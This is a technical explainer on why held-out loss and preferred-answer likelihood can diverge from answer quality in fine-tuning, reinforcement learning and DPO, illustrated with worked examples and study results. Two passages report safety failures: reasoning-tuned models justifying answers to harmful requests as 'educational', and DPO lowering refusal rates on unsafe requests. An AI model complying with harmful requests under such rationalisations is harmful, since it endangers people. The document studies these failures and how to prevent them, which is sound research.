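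Even when these requests to OpenAI work, they return probabilities for the tokens the model has just written, but the test needs probabilities for an answer someone else supplied. The requests can sometimes still score a one-word reference answer, because it may appear among the listed alternatives to the model's first token. With reasoning switched off, however, that score follows an empty chain of thought. Scoring whole reference answers after real chains of thought generally requires a model whose weights the researcher can run.

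## Held-out loss after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The likelihood of preferred answers is most likely to track good behaviour during supervised fine-tuning, because training optimises the same quantity that the test measures. Developers usually hold back some examples and compute the model's average loss on them, the *validation loss*, during training. The usual advice is to stop training when this loss begins to rise, because the model is then memorising its training examples.

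### Early signs of a mismatch

OpenAI went against this advice when it built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. The validation loss got worse after the first epoch, but further epochs improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the answers, so the team used the reward model's scores to choose the final version.

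A year later, in *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on only 1,000 carefully selected examples. They measured its perplexity on 2,000 held-out answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of the model's own answers from 1 to 6. Perplexity and quality both rose as training went on. They had no automatic measure they trusted, so they used 50 development prompts to choose a version by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs.

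The LIMA result doesn't show that worse perplexity causes better answers, because any two quantities that rise during the same training run will correlate. Part of the rise in perplexity may also reflect style, since only 400 of the 1,000 training examples came from Stack Exchange and the team wrote 200 of the others in the uniform tone of an assistant. But a developer who chose the version with the lowest perplexity would still have chosen a worse assistant.

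### How one wording takes over

Suppose experts answer a question in ten equally good wordings, each equally common, and a developer saves three versions of a model during fine-tuning:

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the model's favourite wording | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Probability of each of the other nine | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Probability of a bad answer | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
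| Average loss on the experts' answers (nats) | 2.53 | 2.77 | 4.16 |

The late version gives a twentieth as many bad answers as the early one, yet its loss is much higher. Its loss falls by 0.21 nats because it avoids bad answers, but rises by 1.84 nats because it puts little probability on nine of the ten wordings. The earlier example of two models with opposite rankings worked the same way, but here the reversal happens within a single training run.

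Repeated passes encourage this concentration. After the first epoch, the model has seen every example, and it can reduce its training loss further by becoming more certain of their exact words. That certainty then carries over to new prompts. Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, pushed this to an extreme by training models for 20 epochs on 2,000 short passages, until the training loss was almost zero. On 300 other texts, the results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

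| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 13.1 | 103 |
| Entropy of the next-token distribution | 3.47 | 1.46 |
| Average probability of the top token | 48% | 74% |
| Continuations that people rated at least as good as the original text | 25.6% | 42.9% |

In one test passage, the word after "Manchester" was "City". Training cut the probability of "City" from 21 to 2 per cent and raised that of "United" from 42 to 93 per cent. The loss on this word rose from 1.56 to 3.91 nats, although "United" would also have been a good continuation. Training on the same passages in a different order noticeably changed the model's predictions, so chance partly decides which wording the model comes to favour.

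The ratings in the table are for text generated by always picking the most probable token, which makes ordinary models repeat themselves. With sampling instead, people rated 38.5 per cent of the original model's continuations at least as good as the original text, so most of the gain came from reducing repetition. The models were also continuing stories and articles rather than answering questions.

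*Beyond Temperature* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure with a smaller model and found that the trained model's most probable token differed from the original model's at 43 per cent of steps. Concentration alone, such as that produced by a lower sampling temperature, never changes which token is most probable, so the training must also have changed how the model ranked tokens.

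You can't tell from a high loss whether the model's most likely answer is good. If the late version in the first table assigned a probability of 0.90 to a bad answer and 0.01 to each of the ten good wordings, its loss would rise from 4.16 to 4.61 nats, and its rate of bad answers would rise from 1 to 90 per cent.

### Newer fine-tuning experiments

The mismatch also occurs in models that reason before answering. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B on long worked solutions, keeping the number of training updates fixed. One pass through 51,200 examples gave an average accuracy of 17 per cent on three sets of hard mathematics and science questions, while 32 passes through 1,600 examples gave 39 per cent. As the number of passes increased, the loss on 1,000 held-out examples rose substantially and the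 model's predictions became more certain.

Much of this improvement may have come from the models learning to end their answers. Those trained for one epoch finished only 24 per cent of their answers within the 30,000-token limit, while those trained for 32 epochs finished about 89 per cent. Like refusing, ending an answer depends on a few tokens that barely affect the average loss. Too much repetition can also hurt results. Under the same budget, the smaller Qwen3-4B reached 29 per cent after eight epochs but only 12 per cent after 128.

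Accuracy is only one part of alignment. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training repeatedly on a set of long solutions improved reasoning more than training once on a larger set. But fine-tuning on such solutions weakened safety. In their reasoning, the models justified answering harmful requests, for example by claiming that the answer was "for educational purposes". All the training examples were about mathematics, so a held-out set of similar examples would not have contained harmful requests.

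*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) found that lower validation loss tended to go with higher judged quality in models fine-tuned for four business tasks at the AI company Baseten. With the model, dataset and training recipe fixed, Spearman's rank correlation between loss and quality ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 means that lower loss always goes with higher quality and 0 means that the two are unrelated. The relationship did not carry over from one family of models to another. Validation loss rose after about two epochs, as in the earlier studies, but this time judged quality did not improve and the models became worse at following general instructions.

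The difference may come from the data. For each example, a model had drafted an answer and revised it until it passed the same evaluation later used on the fine-tuned models. This gave the examples a consistent target, probably with less varied wording than answers on a forum. The main experiments also lasted only one epoch, which leaves little time for a model to concentrate its probability on one wording. Under those conditions, a high loss is more likely to mean that a model has not yet learned the task.

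Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested several rules for choosing which saved version of a model to keep, a choice Zhou and colleagues had made by hand. Across 60 completed training runs on mathematics, the version with the lowest validation loss was 0.70 percentage points less accurate than the last version. Across 12 new runs on common-sense questions, the difference was 0.96 points. Choosing the version whose written answers were most accurate worked better than using the loss, but gave no clear gain over keeping the last version.

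These differences are small, but more validation data did little to remove them. In the mathematics runs, increasing the validation set from 32 examples to about 310 improved the choice based on loss by only 0.05 points, which could easily be chance. The same increase improved the choice based on written answers by 0.32 points.

### Predicting the gains from reinforcement learning

The strongest evidence for held-out loss comes from experiments with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, after supervised fine-tuning. Developers have tended to assume that the fine-tuned model with the best benchmark scores will also be the best after reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in mathematics, using more than a million GPU hours.

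They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct on different numbers of worked solutions for different numbers of epochs, then put each version through reinforcement learning. They tried to predict the final accuracy, averaged over seven benchmarks, from three measurements taken beforehand. The first was accuracy on a single attempt, and the second was the loss on held-out solutions. The third was *Pass@64*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. The table gives the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual results, and R², the share of the variation in final accuracy that the prediction explains:

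| | Llama, Spearman | Mistral, Spearman | Llama, R² | Mistral, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt accuracy | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

The R² figures for Mistral are quite uncertain, but held-out loss had a higher R² than single-attempt accuracy in every column. Versions trained on the same examples for eight epochs scored better before reinforcement learning than those trained for two, but worse afterwards. Their held-out loss had already risen sharply, a sign of trouble that didn't show in their benchmark scores.

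Kang and colleagues suggest that developers first discard any version with both lower accuracy and higher held-out loss than another, then rank the rest by Pass@64. To predict final accuracy, developers can put a few versions through reinforcement learning and fit a line to the results.

The concentration mechanism is a likely explanation. This kind of reinforcement learning makes progress on a problem only if at least one of the model's attempts is correct. Suppose one model always solves 60 per cent of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 50 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The first is more accurate on a single attempt, but the second solves practically every problem at least once in 64 attempts, so it can learn from all of them. A model that has settled on one approach to each problem is more like the first, and high loss on other people's solutions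 is a sign that a model has done this.

These results are therefore compatible with those from InstructGPT and LIMA, where the loss also got worse while the model's current answers got better. Kang and colleagues found that the loss predicted how much the model could still improve, so a developer may have good reason to choose one version of a model for release and another for further training.

Held-out loss can't compare models fine-tuned on different datasets, because part of the difference then reflects which dataset the held-out examples resemble. For that comparison, Pass@64 alone gave correlations of 0.94 and 0.98, against about 0.7 for single-attempt accuracy. Kang and colleagues also tried Qwen3 models, but these reached much the same final accuracy whichever fine-tuning they had received, so there was little to predict. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026)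 independently supports the finding that early scores can mislead. In that study, the training method with the lowest accuracy before reinforcement learning had the highest accuracy after it.

### Better assistants, worse predictors

In preference tuning, the mismatch extends to nearly all text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with assistants built from them using human feedback. It measured perplexity on nine collections, including Wikipedia, scientific papers, recent BBC news, instruction data and conversations with chat assistants. The assistants had higher perplexity than their base models on all nine, even on the chat data, which is much closer than Wikipedia to what they had been trained to write.

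The base models still predicted text better after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on text from each collection, which suggests that the assistants hadn't merely stopped using an ability they still had. The assistants also got worse at ranking the possible next words, which overconfidence alone can't explain because it doesn't change the ranking. The researchers had the models guess the last word of passages and counted how many wrong words they ranked above the right one. The average rose from 7.6 to 10.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

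The assistants were, however, very good at predicting their own text. When continuing its own answers, an assistant gave its top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base model. On text written by people, assistants were slightly less certain than base models by one measure, the number of tokens given more than a negligible probability. Teacher forcing on a human answer therefore makes an assistant predict text it is less confident about than its own.

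The researchers then sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. They adjusted the sampling so that short phrases varied about as much in the base model's answers as in the assistant's. Even so, on average 60 per cent of the assistant's answers to a prompt shared the same ten-token phrase. Long stretches recurred word for word and in the same order, with more varied text between them. The researchers call the repeated stretches *anchor spans* and compare them to an outline.

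*Predicting vs. Acting* explains this as a consequence of planning. A model can plan a long answer only if it can roughly predict what it will write later. If its later sentences were random, nothing it wrote now could improve the ending. Returning to familiar phrases makes the rest of the answer predictable to the model. A model that predicts other people's documents must instead preserve all the uncertainty about what they might write next. The paper argues that a model of fixed size must therefore give up some ability at one task to do well at the other.

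The measurements are better evidence that the trade-off exists in these models than that it is unavoidable. *RLP*, which rewards a model for reasoning that helps it predict text, lowered perplexity on Wikipedia articles as well as on reasoning data. Whether reinforcement learning makes a model a worse predictor therefore depends on the objective.

Later work on reasoning models has found a similar narrowing. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that the base model's own solutions, both correct and incorrect, became less and less probable under the trained model as reinforcement learning on checkable problems proceeded. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) instead measured how probable the trained models' reasoning was under the base model. Reasoning written after reinforcement learning was about as predictable to the base model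 as reasoning written before it, whereas reasoning written after supervised fine-tuning was much less predictable.

A small example reconciles the two findings. Suppose a base model uses each of ten solution methods 10 per cent of the time, and reinforcement learning raises one of them to 91 per cent and lowers the others to 1 per cent each. The base model's average loss on the trained model's solutions is 2.30 nats, the same as its loss on its own solutions. The trained model's average loss on the base model's solutions is 4.15 nats. If all ten methods are correct, this increase does not reflect a change in accuracy.

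### Forecasting words and choosing them

If a weather service gives rain a probability of 0.01 and it often rains after such forecasts, the forecasts are wrong. An assistant that gives an answer a probability of 0.01 will write that answer about once in 100 responses, so someone else writing it doesn't show that the assistant made a mistake.

Reinforcement learning trains a model for the second role. If r(y) is the reward for answer y, the model's expected reward is

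Σ q(y) r(y)

Expected reward, like the naive linear score, is highest when all the probability is on the best outcome. If one good answer gets a slightly higher reward than another, a model that maximises expected reward never writes the second.

Developers often restrain this tendency. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model. If s(y) is that model's probability of y and β is the strength of the penalty, the model maximises

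Σ q(y) [r(y) − β ln(q(y) / s(y))]

The best distribution is q(y) = s(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the shifted optimum from the forecaster's dilemma, with e^(r(y)/β) as the weight, which can be extreme. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives two good answers a probability of 0.5 each, their rewards are 1 and 2, and β is 0.2. The optimum gives the first answer a probability of 0.007 and the second 0.993. If each makes up half of the preferred answers, the average loss on them rises from 0.69 to 2.51 nats, although every answer the model writes is still good.

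Reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse at some standard language tasks. To recover some of that ability, its developers added a training term that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text from its original training data. This made little difference to which answers people preferred. The likelihood of ordinary text and the quality of the answers were separate enough for the developers to train for both at once.

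If a question has only one acceptable answer, a high loss on that answer still means failure for a model that writes its own answers. If there are many acceptable answers, a model with a high loss on the preferred one may write a different good answer, write a bad one, or be unable to produce the preferred answer at all.

Developers can partly distinguish these cases by specifying features of the reference answer in the prompt, such as its length, format and point of view. If the loss then falls sharply, the model could write such an answer but normally writes a different one. If the loss stays high, the model may have lost the ability to predict that kind of text, as the retraining tests on Llama 2 and OLMo suggest can happen. This would matter for an assistant that has to draft letters in a customer's style, even if its ordinary answers were excellent.

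## Why preference tuning can make preferred answers less likely

Supervised fine-tuning raises the likelihood of the examples it trains on, but DPO often lowers the likelihood of its chosen answers, even while the model ranks more training pairs correctly. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The probabilities of all answers add to 1, so other answers must gain whatever the chosen and rejected ones lose. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

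### A loss that depends only on a difference

The derivation of DPO starts from the previous section's formula for the distribution that maximises reward with a KL penalty:

q(y) = s(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here s is the fine-tuned model, r the reward and β the penalty strength. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, used this formula in reverse, to read a reward off the model's probabilities. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, give the steps in compact form. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

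r(y) = β ln(q(y) / s(y)) + β ln Z

DPO also assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring answer c to answer d depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(c preferred to d) = σ(r(c) − r(d)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. When we substitute the formula for the reward, β ln Z appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels. For a chosen answer c and a rejected answer d, this leaves

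loss = −ln σ(β [ln(q(c) / s(c)) − ln(q(d) / s(d))])

This is a log score, but it grades a forecast of which answer the annotator will pick, whereas perplexity grades a forecast of the text. The cancellation is what makes DPO cheap, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. It also means that the loss depends only on how far the chosen answer has moved relative to the rejected one. With a penalty strength of 0.1:

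| Change in chosen log-likelihood (nats) | Change in rejected log-likelihood (nats) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| +10 | −20 | 0.05 |
| −30 | −60 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the chosen answer has become about ten trillion times less probable, but the loss is the same as in the row above.

The formula doesn't determine where the lost probability goes. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves this in general. If a model minimises the DPO loss, we can multiply its probabilities for all the answers to a prompt that occur in the data by the same factor, say 0.01. The ratios between them stay the same, so the new model also minimises the loss. The probability taken from these answers could go to excellent answers, gibberish or dangerous advice.

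Pipano and colleagues show that the same loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the data. For each of those answers, the penalty is proportional to t ln t, where t is the new probability divided by the old one. This penalty is smallest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. If some answer outside the data earns at least as high a reward as any answer in the data, the optimum under that objective cuts the probability of every answer in the data, including the chosen ones, to at most 37 per cent of its old value.

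### Why both answers fall together

The loss allows both likelihoods to fall but does not require it. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain why training so often takes this route. Let g_c be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-likelihood, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises it fastest, and let g_d be the same for the rejected answer. A DPO step moves the parameters along g_c − g_d. To a first approximation, the log-likelihoods then change by

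chosen answer: C × (|g_c|² − g_c · g_d)

rejected answer: C × (g_c · g_d − |g_d|²)

C is a positive number, and the product g_c · g_d measures how much the gradients for the chosen and rejected answers overlap. If they did not overlap, the chosen answer would become more likely and the rejected one less likely. But two answers to the same prompt usually share words and meaning, so lowering the likelihood of one also lowers the likelihood of the other. Suppose |g_c|² is 1, |g_d|² is 4 and the overlap is 1.5. The chosen answer changes by −0.5C and the rejected one by −2.5C, so the margin grows by 2C while both fall.

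Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected answer's gradient was larger than the preferred answer's, which makes it more likely that both log-likelihoods will fall. On a dataset of Reddit post summaries, both rose overall for Mistral 7B but fell for Llama 3 8B. A joint rise is also dangerous when the rejected answers are unsafe, because the model becomes more likely to produce them.

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the way a model represents text. A language model condenses the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers, its *hidden embedding*, and stores another list for each token in its vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Higher scores mean higher probabilities. Training on one pair of single-token answers moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's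 list. This raises the score of any token whose list lines up with that difference, whether or not the token resembles the chosen one.

A made-up model with two numbers per list shows how this can go wrong. Let "No" be (−2, 1), "Never" (−3, 0) and "Yes" (2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1). Both words are negative, so the subtraction removes most of what they share, and the remainder happens to point towards "Yes". Adding (1, 1) to the hidden embedding has this effect:

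| | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| "Never" (rejected) | −3 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| "Yes" | +3 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

"No" is now 63 times as probable as "Never", up from 8.5 times, so the DPO loss has improved. Real training also changes the tokens' lists, and the full analysis includes those changes.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings at every position, giving a total H_c for the chosen answer and H_d for the rejected one. Their *centered hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES, is

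CHES = H_c · H_d − |H_c|²

This condition has the same form as the one on gradients, where the chosen answer becomes less likely if g_c · g_d exceeds |g_c|². But embeddings take much less compute, since they need only a single pass over the data.

To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, by it and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. For every model, the likelihood of the chosen answers fell more in groups with higher scores. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen answers became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had proposed as the cause, did not predict the falls.

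Ren and Sutherland describe another mechanism, the *squeezing effect*, which Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, reproduce and try to prevent. Once the two answers have diverged, training pushes down the rejected answer's tokens in places where it pushes no chosen token up. A small push against one token lowers that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. The most probable token therefore gains the most. One large step of this kind gives:

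| | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Second token | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Third token | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Rejected token | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The rejected token's probability was below 0.01 to begin with, yet the top token's probability rose by 0.15. Nearly all of that increase came from other tokens that had not been rejected. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prediction, probability can also shift toward the top tokens in the chosen answer, making its less predictable words less likely.

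Mouiche and Bahi measured how DPO on conversations collected by Anthropic changed log-likelihoods in Pythia-410M, a small model. Log-likelihood fell by 11.9 nats for chosen answers, 26.4 for rejected ones and 27.6 for unrelated ones, while it rose by 5.9 for the model's most probable outputs. The same training hardly changed the likelihood of chosen answers in LLaMA-7B, and training on UltraFeedback raised it by 1.1 nats. So whether DPO makes chosen answers less likely depends on both the model and the data.

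These accounts are compatible but raise different concerns. If squeezing is the main cause, probability moves to what the model already tends to write, which could be fine. But it can move to an answer with the opposite meaning if the main cause is the geometry of the embeddings.

### When "No" over "Never" produces "Yes"

Razin and colleagues demonstrated the harmful case in about the simplest setting possible. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned three models to reply with a particular word, and then ran DPO on a single prompt with two one-token answers. Earlier explanations had blamed long answers or interference between many training examples, and this design excludes both. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts:

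| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" with a space in front, but also "Yes" |
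| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

The largest fall in the chosen token's likelihood in the table is harmless, because Llama 3 almost stopped writing "Yes" in its original form but switched to other forms of the same word. Gemma's fall was much smaller, but it moved some probability to the opposite answer. A developer who looked only at the chosen token's likelihood would have mistakenly worried about Llama 3 rather than Gemma.

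The same thing can happen in safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to increase refusals in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most dangerous requests. Refusing was the only goal, whereas safety training often has to balance refusals against helpfulness. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not, refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. After DPO on these pairs, the share of training prompts refused fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma, with similar falls on held-out prompts.

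In over 70 per cent of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Here, training pushed down one refusal in favour of another, much as it had pushed down "Never" in favour of "No", and some of the probability went to answers that complied. The problem was visible in the length-adjusted CHES score, which tended to be higher for pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers than for pairs with one of each. Training on either kind of matched pair alone also reduced refusals.

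When the researchers kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores, DPO raised the refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but the rates fell again when they kept more. Adding a loss term that rewards the likelihood of the chosen answer also prevented the fall in refusal rates, though it raised them less than filtering did. With a separate set of pairs, written by a variety of models and labelled by people, the chosen answers became more likely and the refusal rates did not fall, so DPO itself does not make models unsafe.

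Discarding at least 85 per cent of a dataset loses a lot of training data, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that near-tied pairs still hold useful information. Their method leaves these pairs out of the DPO loss and uses them to test small random changes to the model. It checks whether each change makes the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, then combines the results into an update. The paper reports better win rates than existing methods on models from five families, with and without a correction for length. But it defines near-ties by the two answers' likelihoods, so it may not pick out the same pairs as CHES. For refusals, a developer who already has the judge's labels could probably get much of the benefit by dropping every pair in which both answers refuse or both comply.

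### Falling likelihood with better answers

Optimizing the reward correctly can even lower the chosen answer's likelihood, because "chosen" only means better than one alternative. Suppose a model initially gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.2, the rejected one 0.2 and a third, better answer 0.6. Their rewards are 1, 0 and 2, and β is 1. The formula at the start of the derivation then gives new probabilities of 0.11, 0.04 and 0.86. The model improves because the third answer becomes more likely, even though both answers in the pair become less likely.

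In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why real models often still work well after tuning makes preferred answers less likely. They ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraFeedback and compared each token's log-probability before and after. Most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the token that fell most in each answer typically lost about 10. A few tokens therefore account for much of the fall in an answer's likelihood, and the model's other predictions change little.

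They judged quality with AlpacaEval 2, in which a model compares the assistant's answers with GPT-4's. After DPO, Llama's win rate rose from 18.8 to 21.7 per cent when corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. Without the correction, it fell from 25.1 to 24.2 per cent, well within the margin of error. So the evidence that Llama's answers improved depends on the correction. Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B improved with and without it, but the paper's main plots of falling likelihood are for Llama.

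A drop in likelihood can be harmful even when it comes from a few outlier tokens. The model may stop refusing if the token that loses 10 nats is the first word of a refusal, whereas nobody will notice if it is an odd choice of adjective.

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained two sizes of Cohere's Command R model with DPO and two related methods, at six settings each. Throughout training they recorded the likelihood of held-out chosen answers, along with a reward model's estimate of how often the tuned model's answers would beat those of GPT-3.5-Turbo. Neither a higher likelihood nor a larger margin over rejected answers reliably went with a higher win probability. Models with higher likelihood tended to recall facts better, while those with slightly lower likelihood gave more varied answers and did better on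 new prompts. A curve fitted the results with about a quarter less error than a straight line. Any such curve fits at least as well as a line, and checkpoints from one run are not independent, but the improvement is large enough to suggest that the best likelihood lies in the middle.

The study also identified two signs that the likelihood of the chosen answers has fallen too far, both based on the ten most probable tokens at each position. The first is entropy that rises and then begins to fall. The entropy rises at first because the chosen answers' tokens are still the most probable but by a shrinking margin, which makes the probabilities more even. If it then begins to fall, other tokens have become more probable. The second sign is a fall in the ten tokens' combined probability, which means that the output is becoming more random. The model may even switch languages in the middle of an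 answer.

Speech provides a cleaner test, because a speech recogniser can count wrong words, while many different recordings of the same sentence are equally correct. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, tuned two systems that generate speech as a sequence of tokens. The chosen examples were either human recordings or the output of a stronger synthesiser, and the rejected ones were the system's own attempts. Besides DPO, they used methods such as APO-zero, which acts on the chosen and rejected likelihoods separately. Every combination of rising or falling likelihood with better or worse speech occurred:

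| System, method and source of chosen speech | Change in likelihood of chosen speech (nats per token) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, DPO, synthesiser | −0.32 | 3.87% to 3.27% |
| CosyVoice, DPO, recordings | −0.35 | 3.87% to 4.59% |
| CosyVoice, APO-zero, synthesiser | +0.15 | 3.87% to 3.32% |
| GPT-SoVITS, APO-zero, recordings | +0.14 | 9.50% to 11.78% |

In the first two rows, likelihood fell by almost the same amount but the results were opposite, and each result kept its direction on a second test set. The last row is weaker evidence, because the system's error rate improved from 4.27 to 3.83 per cent on the second set. Most of the figures also lack confidence intervals. Even so, the likelihood of the expert speech was clearly a poor guide to which systems had become easier to understand.

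### Remedies that hold the likelihood up

If displacement were DPO's main problem, preventing it should improve the answers. Researchers have tried several ways to prevent it, with mixed results.

The most direct fix is to add the ordinary loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss. According to Shi and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3.1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron both did this. *DPO-Positive*, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead adds a penalty only when the chosen answer becomes less probable than it was before training. In the worked example, a penalty equal to the chosen answer's fall of 30 nats would cancel the whole difference and return the loss to 0.69, so making both answers less probable would not reduce the loss.

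Im and colleagues compared both with their own method, N-DPO. It averages log-likelihoods over each answer's length and adds a penalty if the combined probability of the chosen and rejected answers moves away from its starting value. The chosen answer can then rise only about as much as the rejected one falls. The length-corrected win rates were:

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
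| Before preference tuning | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| DPO with added likelihood term | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |

The two methods that push hardest to keep the chosen answers likely did worse than plain DPO on all three models, and the added likelihood term ruined Llama's answers. This is possibly because UltraFeedback's answers come from many models, so making them more likely may have pulled Llama towards writing that was worse than its own. But the likelihood term also raised Mistral's average on seven multiple-choice benchmarks by 3.9 points, while DPO lowered it by 2.8. N-DPO, which also reduces displacement, had the best win rates, so the problem is how a method keeps the likelihood up. In the refusal experiment, where the chosen answers were mostly what the developers wanted, the same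 kind of likelihood term had helped.

*DPO-Shift*, by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), multiplies the rejected answer's term in the loss by a number f between 0 and 1, so that making the rejected answer less likely reduces the loss by less. A smaller f preserves more of the chosen answer's likelihood but produces a smaller margin. The paper recommends values near 1, which do little to keep the chosen answer's likelihood from falling. In the worked example, with f at 0.95, the loss still falls to 0.065 when the chosen answer drops by 30 nats and the rejected answer by 60. The loss stops rewarding that change only when f is lowered to 0.5. Yang and colleagues report better results than DPO on MT-Bench, a test with judged conversations, and in a separate win-rate comparison. But when Mouiche and Bahi tried the method on Pythia-410M, chosen answers still lost 10.6 nats, compared with 11.9 under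 DPO.

The paper's own method, Gate-DPO, adds a gate that gradually removes the training pressure against a rejected answer once that answer has become improbable. With the gate, the log-probability of chosen answers rose by about 1.2 nats. In 32 comparisons by model judges, methods with the gate won between 52.0 and 68.7 per cent of the time against the same methods without it. The comparisons used only 30 prompts, so the smaller wins could easily be due to chance.

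Pipano and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with one that is smallest when an answer's probability stays the same. In the resulting loss, SquaredPO, each log-ratio counts for more as the answer's probability falls. With a penalty strength of 0.1 and the chosen answer unchanged, the rejected answer needs to fall by only 2.5 nats to bring the loss down to 0.05, whereas DPO needs 30. Training therefore runs out of reasons to push much earlier. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the original model:

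| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Chosen answers lost likelihood under both methods, but far less under SquaredPO. After one pass through the training data, this difference had no visible effect on behaviour, and scores on two general benchmarks were nearly equal. With more training, DPO made the summaries much worse, while SquaredPO kept them about as good as before. But SquaredPO's win rate of 51 per cent is hardly an improvement on the original model, so the method mainly prevented damage.

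Likelihood was of little use as an early warning in this experiment. Of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6 per cent became even less likely in each of the next three. Likelihood was already falling while DPO's summaries were still as good as the original model's.

### What a fall in likelihood can diagnose

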